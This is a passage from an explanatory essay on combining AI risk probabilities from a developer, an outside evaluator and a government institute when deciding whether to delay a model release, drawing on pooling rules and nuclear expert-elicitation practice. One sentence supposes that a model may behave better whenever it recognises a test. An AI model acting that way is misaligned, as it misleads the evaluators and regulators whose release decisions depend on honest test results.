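| Government institute | 6% | 0.0638 | 6.32 |

The official will delay the release if the probability is 10% or more. This threshold suits someone who thinks the attack would do ten times as much harm as the delay, and that the delay would prevent it. All three reports are below 10% but above the prior, so every assessor has seen something worrying.

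With equal weights, the three main pooling rules give very different answers:

- **Linear pool:** (2% + 4% + 6%) / 3 = 4.0%.
- **Logarithmic pool:** the cube root of 0.0204 × 0.0417 × 0.0638 is 0.0379, a probability of 3.6%.
- **Multiplicative pool:** 0.0101 × 2.02 × 4.13 × 6.32 is about 0.53, a probability of 34.7%.

The official would release the model under either of the first two rules and delay it under the multiplicative pool. To choose between them, the official needs to find out what evidence each assessor used.

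### Mapping the evidence

Suppose the developer gave its complete test logs to the other two assessors, and the institute then ran tests of its own. The official doesn't yet know whether the evaluator also ran tests or only read the logs.

If the evaluator ran its own tests, all three reports include the logs, which on the developer's reading support a probability of 2%. The official should therefore start from 2% instead of 1%, so that the logs count only once. The institute's tests raised the odds from 0.0204 to 0.0638, a likelihood ratio of 3.13. The evaluator's tests raised them from 0.0204 to 0.0417, a ratio of 2.04. The combined odds are

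0.0204 × 3.13 × 2.04 = 0.130

which is a probability of 11.5%. This calculation assumes that the other two assessors read the logs as the developer did, and that their own tests err independently.

If the evaluator only reread the logs, its 4% and the developer's 2% are two opinions about the same evidence. Multiplying them would count the logs twice, so the official should average them. With no reason to trust one reading more than the other, the official can take the geometric mean of the odds, which is 0.0292, or 2.8%. The institute's tests are still separate evidence, so their ratio applies in full:

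0.0292 × 3.13 = 0.091

This is a probability of 8.4%. Averaging the two probabilities instead of their log-odds would give a starting point of 3% and a result of 8.8%, so the type of average matters little here.

The ratio of 3.13 is less certain. It compares the institute's report with the developer's reading of the logs, but the institute may have read the logs differently. If the institute agreed with the evaluator that the logs alone supported 4%, its tests raised the odds by a factor of only 1.53, and the combined probability is 4.3%. If the institute's reading was 2.8%, the combined probability is 6.0%, the same as the institute reported. The official can settle this by asking the institute what probability it would have given before running its tests.

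### How the overlap decides the action

| What the assessors used | Combined probability | Delay the release? |
|---|---|---|
| All three used the same evidence | 3.6% | No |
| The evaluator reread the logs, and the institute added tests | 8.4% | No |
| The evaluator and the institute each added tests to the logs | 11.5% | Yes |
| All three used separate evidence | 34.7% | Yes |

The reports are the same in every row, so the right decision depends on what the evaluator did. The answer may lie between the two middle rows if the evaluator ran a few tests and also read the logs more pessimistically. The evaluator's odds are about twice the developer's. The combined probability reaches 10% if new tests account for at least 55% of that gap, measured in log-odds.

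Even if the evaluator did run tests, 11.5% is only just above the threshold, and it is correct only if the errors in those tests are uncorrelated with the errors in the institute's. The official can see how much this matters by using the earlier formula for correlated assessors, with 2% as the anchor and the two sets of tests treated as equally good. A correlation of 0.1 lowers the result to 9.9%, and a correlation of 0.5 lowers it to 6.6%. The official should therefore ask whether both sets of tests took place and how they differed.

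An official who can't get answers can treat the rows of the table as rival models and average their results. Suppose that, after considering the three reports, the official thinks there is a 60% chance that the evaluator only reread the logs and a 40% chance that it ran independent tests. The combined probability is then 9.6%, just below the threshold. If the official lowers the chance of independent tests to 35% and gives the other 5% to the possibility that all three assessors used separate evidence, the combined probability rises to 10.8%, above the threshold. A small chance of full independence can change the decision because the probability in that case is so high.

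### Why the average is not always the cautious choice

Averaging can understate the risk, even though it may seem cautious because it avoids the extreme figures that multiplication can produce. In this example, the average is 4.0%, less than half of what the evidence supports if the institute's tests are new and the official has measured them correctly. Even the highest report, 6%, would be too low. When assessors have separate evidence of danger, any rule that stays within the range of their reports will understate the risk.

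The average overstates the risk when assessors have separate evidence of safety. Suppose the prior for another model is 20% and all three assessors report 12%. If each found different reassuring evidence, the multiplicative pool correctly gives 3.9%. An official who used the average of 12% would delay the release unnecessarily.

But if all three read the same reassuring logs, the correct figure is 12%. Multiplying would count the same evidence three times, and the official would release a model whose risk is above the threshold. Evidence from separate tests can also overlap if the model behaves better whenever it recognises a test.

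### A general procedure

The same steps work for other groups of assessors:

1. **Align the event.** Make sure that every probability refers to the same harm, period, model version and safeguards. Convert or set aside any that don't.
2. **List the evidence.** Ask each assessor what it used, where that came from and what probability it started with.
3. **Separate shared from private evidence.** Ask what probability the shared evidence alone would support. Treat different readings of one item as opinions about it, not as further items.
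4. **Combine.** Average the readings of the shared evidence, then multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio of each independent private finding.
5. **Vary the overlap.** Repeat the calculation for every plausible account of who used what, and for a range of correlations between the private findings.
6. **Report a range.** Give the results with the assumptions behind them, and say which assumption would change the decision.

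In the example, the official might report a probability between 4% and 12%. The lower end applies if the evaluator only reread the logs and the institute shared its gloomier reading, and the upper end applies if both ran independent tests. The 34.7% doesn't belong in the range once the official confirms that both outside assessors used the developer's logs.

If both outside assessors ran tests, leaving out the evaluator gives a pooled probability of 6%, and leaving out the institute gives 4%, so the decision to delay depends on both sets of tests. The developer's report adds no evidence that the others lack, but the official can learn from it what probability the logs support. An official who ignored it and pooled the other two reports from the 1% prior would count the logs twice and get 20.8%.

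The US Department of Energy's *Seismic Hazard Position* makes this kind of comparison, showing the average earthquake hazard at its Savannah River Site with and without one ground-motion expert's input.

### How nuclear regulators combine dependent experts

Nuclear regulators have long relied on experts who share much of their evidence. In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute each used expert judgment to estimate the earthquake hazard at nuclear plants in the eastern United States. The scientists worked from the same or similar data. According to the National Research Council, the two studies ranked the sites in about the same order, but Livermore's estimates were consistently higher, and the average hazards sometimes differed by orders of magnitude.

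Researchers at Livermore eventually concluded that the studies differed because they had questioned experts differently. Allowing for this reduced the gap to small factors. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) was less sure. Its *Recommendations for PSHA* (1997), a guide to probabilistic seismic hazard analysis, says that no completely satisfactory explanation had emerged, although many in the field suspected the procedures more than the earth science. Either way, the episode supports aligning the questions before pooling the answers. Anyone who pooled the studies on the assumption that they disagreed because they drew on different evidence would have been combining differences in method.

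The averaging method widened the gap. The National Research Council points out that an arithmetic average of figures spanning several orders of magnitude depends mostly on the largest. SSHAC therefore considers it incomplete to report only the average when the uncertainty is very large.

Current practice avoids much of the problem of unknown overlap by giving every expert the same evidence before asking for a judgment. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (2024) describes three workshops. At the first, the experts examine a common set of data and models. At the second, they give and defend individual judgments, without pressure to agree. A small team then combines the judgments and presents the result to the experts at the third.

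Once everyone has the same evidence, averaging is appropriate and multiplication is not. SSHAC therefore tries to create conditions in which equal weights make sense, and treats other cases as rare. It also aims to represent the range of views that well-informed specialists would hold, whereas the official wants the best single probability for a decision.

Work at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shows how hard it can be to get experts to answer the same question. In a project on leaks of reactor coolant, experts understood "common cause failure" differently, and the project's sponsors stepped in to make sure everyone used the meaning the risk model required. The clarification was useful, but the experts felt pressure from the sponsors. In another case, some experts gave no estimate when they thought a probability was very low but not zero. Their estimates became more consistent after they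 were trained to express such probabilities. AI assessors may need similar training, since they also have to distinguish between very small probabilities.

The guidance also supports applying the team's provisional answer to its intended use, to see whether the outlying opinions would change the decision. The team must keep every expert's judgment and document how it treated the outliers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a separate framework for deciding when an earthquake study needs updating. AI assessments would need updating more often because the models change so quickly.

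The guidance seems to conflict with the procedure above on when to use a geometric average. It cites a finding by Hora (2010) that geometric pooling works best when experts are independent and well calibrated, and does worse relative to the simple average as they become more dependent. The procedure uses a geometric average for two readings of the same logs, which are strongly dependent. But Hora studied whole probability distributions, for which geometric pooling tends to give a narrower spread of values, and that is a drawback if the experts share errors that don't cancel out. A single yes/no probability has no such spread, and in the example the choice of average only changes the result from 8.4% to 8.8%. The choice would matter much more if the two readings were 0.1% and 10%.

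Nuclear practice can't show that the procedure gives accurate probabilities for rare disasters. The guidance relies on the quality of the process because nobody can verify a judgment when the true answer is unknown. But the earthquake studies do show that a flawed process can produce very large differences between competent groups.

### Combining risk models

Climate scientists and weather forecasters also have to combine several models, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes their approach as a guide for AI. Bayesian model averaging is a linear pool that gives more weight to models that have predicted well, much as Raiffa's method does. It has worked well for weather forecasts, where there are many outcomes to learn from, but there is no comparable record for AI catastrophes.

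The paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts and argues that confidence should rise when models built on different assumptions reach similar estimates. This is reasonable if the main doubt is whether the result depends on one set of assumptions, but not if the doubt is about test results that all the models use.

Jackson and colleagues also warn that most current AI risk models treat their own inputs as independent, with little justification. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. An assessor can therefore wrongly assume independence within a single estimate, just as the official might when pooling several. The list of evidence should include any such assumptions, because two assessors who both treat the steps of an attack as independent will make related errors.

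Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, suggest that developers model the risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with fixed thresholds. An auditor who checks only the developer's model and data is rereading the same evidence, as the evaluator did, so the regulator shouldn't multiply the two probabilities.

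Jackson and colleagues suggest that enforcing a threshold may require conservative assumptions and upper-bound estimates. The official could therefore act on the 11.5% until the evaluator explains what it did. The upper bound should still come from a plausible account of the evidence. If the official always assumed full independence, three mildly worrying reports about the same logs would stop almost any release.

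### When to ask for the evidence itself

Pooling is a substitute for seeing the evidence. Neyman points out that when a quantity is the sum of several findings, as in some of the earlier examples, someone who sees the findings can simply add them up.

More information about the overlap is valuable when the plausible results fall on both sides of the threshold, as they do at 10%. With a threshold of 3%, every row of the table would justify a delay, and with a threshold of 50%, none would, so in those cases the official doesn't need to ask for more.

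The official can estimate how valuable the evaluator's answer would be. Suppose a delay causes a loss of 10 units and an attack a loss of 100, and again that there is a 60% chance that the evaluator only reread the logs and a 40% chance that it ran independent tests. Releasing the model without asking has an expected loss of 9.6 units. If the official asks first, they will release the model if the evaluator only reread the logs, with an expected loss of 8.4, and delay it if the evaluator ran independent tests, with a loss of 10. The average is 9.0, so the answer is worth about 0.6 units, or 6% of the loss from a delay. That easily justifies a phone call to the evaluator, though perhaps not a long investigation.

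The official should also look at the evidence directly when assessors read the same item very differently. Averaging 2% and 4% is a way to handle the disagreement over the logs, but a specialist who examined the logs might find that one assessor had made a mistake. The official should do the same when the findings might matter mainly in combination, as in the earlier example of the attack and the safeguards.

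If the official can't judge the evidence alone, the assessors can exchange their files and report again, much as nuclear experts do. This also tests the official's account of how their evidence overlaps. If the institute and the evaluator ran independent tests, and everyone accepts the results, all three new reports should be close to 11.5%. If they settle near 6%, the official needs the assessors' reasons as well as their new numbers. The tests may have overlapped, one assessor may have found a fault in another's work, or the assessors may simply have moved towards the middle of the group.

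SSHAC notes that large uncertainties may be a reason to postpone a decision and do more research. The official may do better to delay briefly and obtain the missing files than to release the model now or delay it for months.
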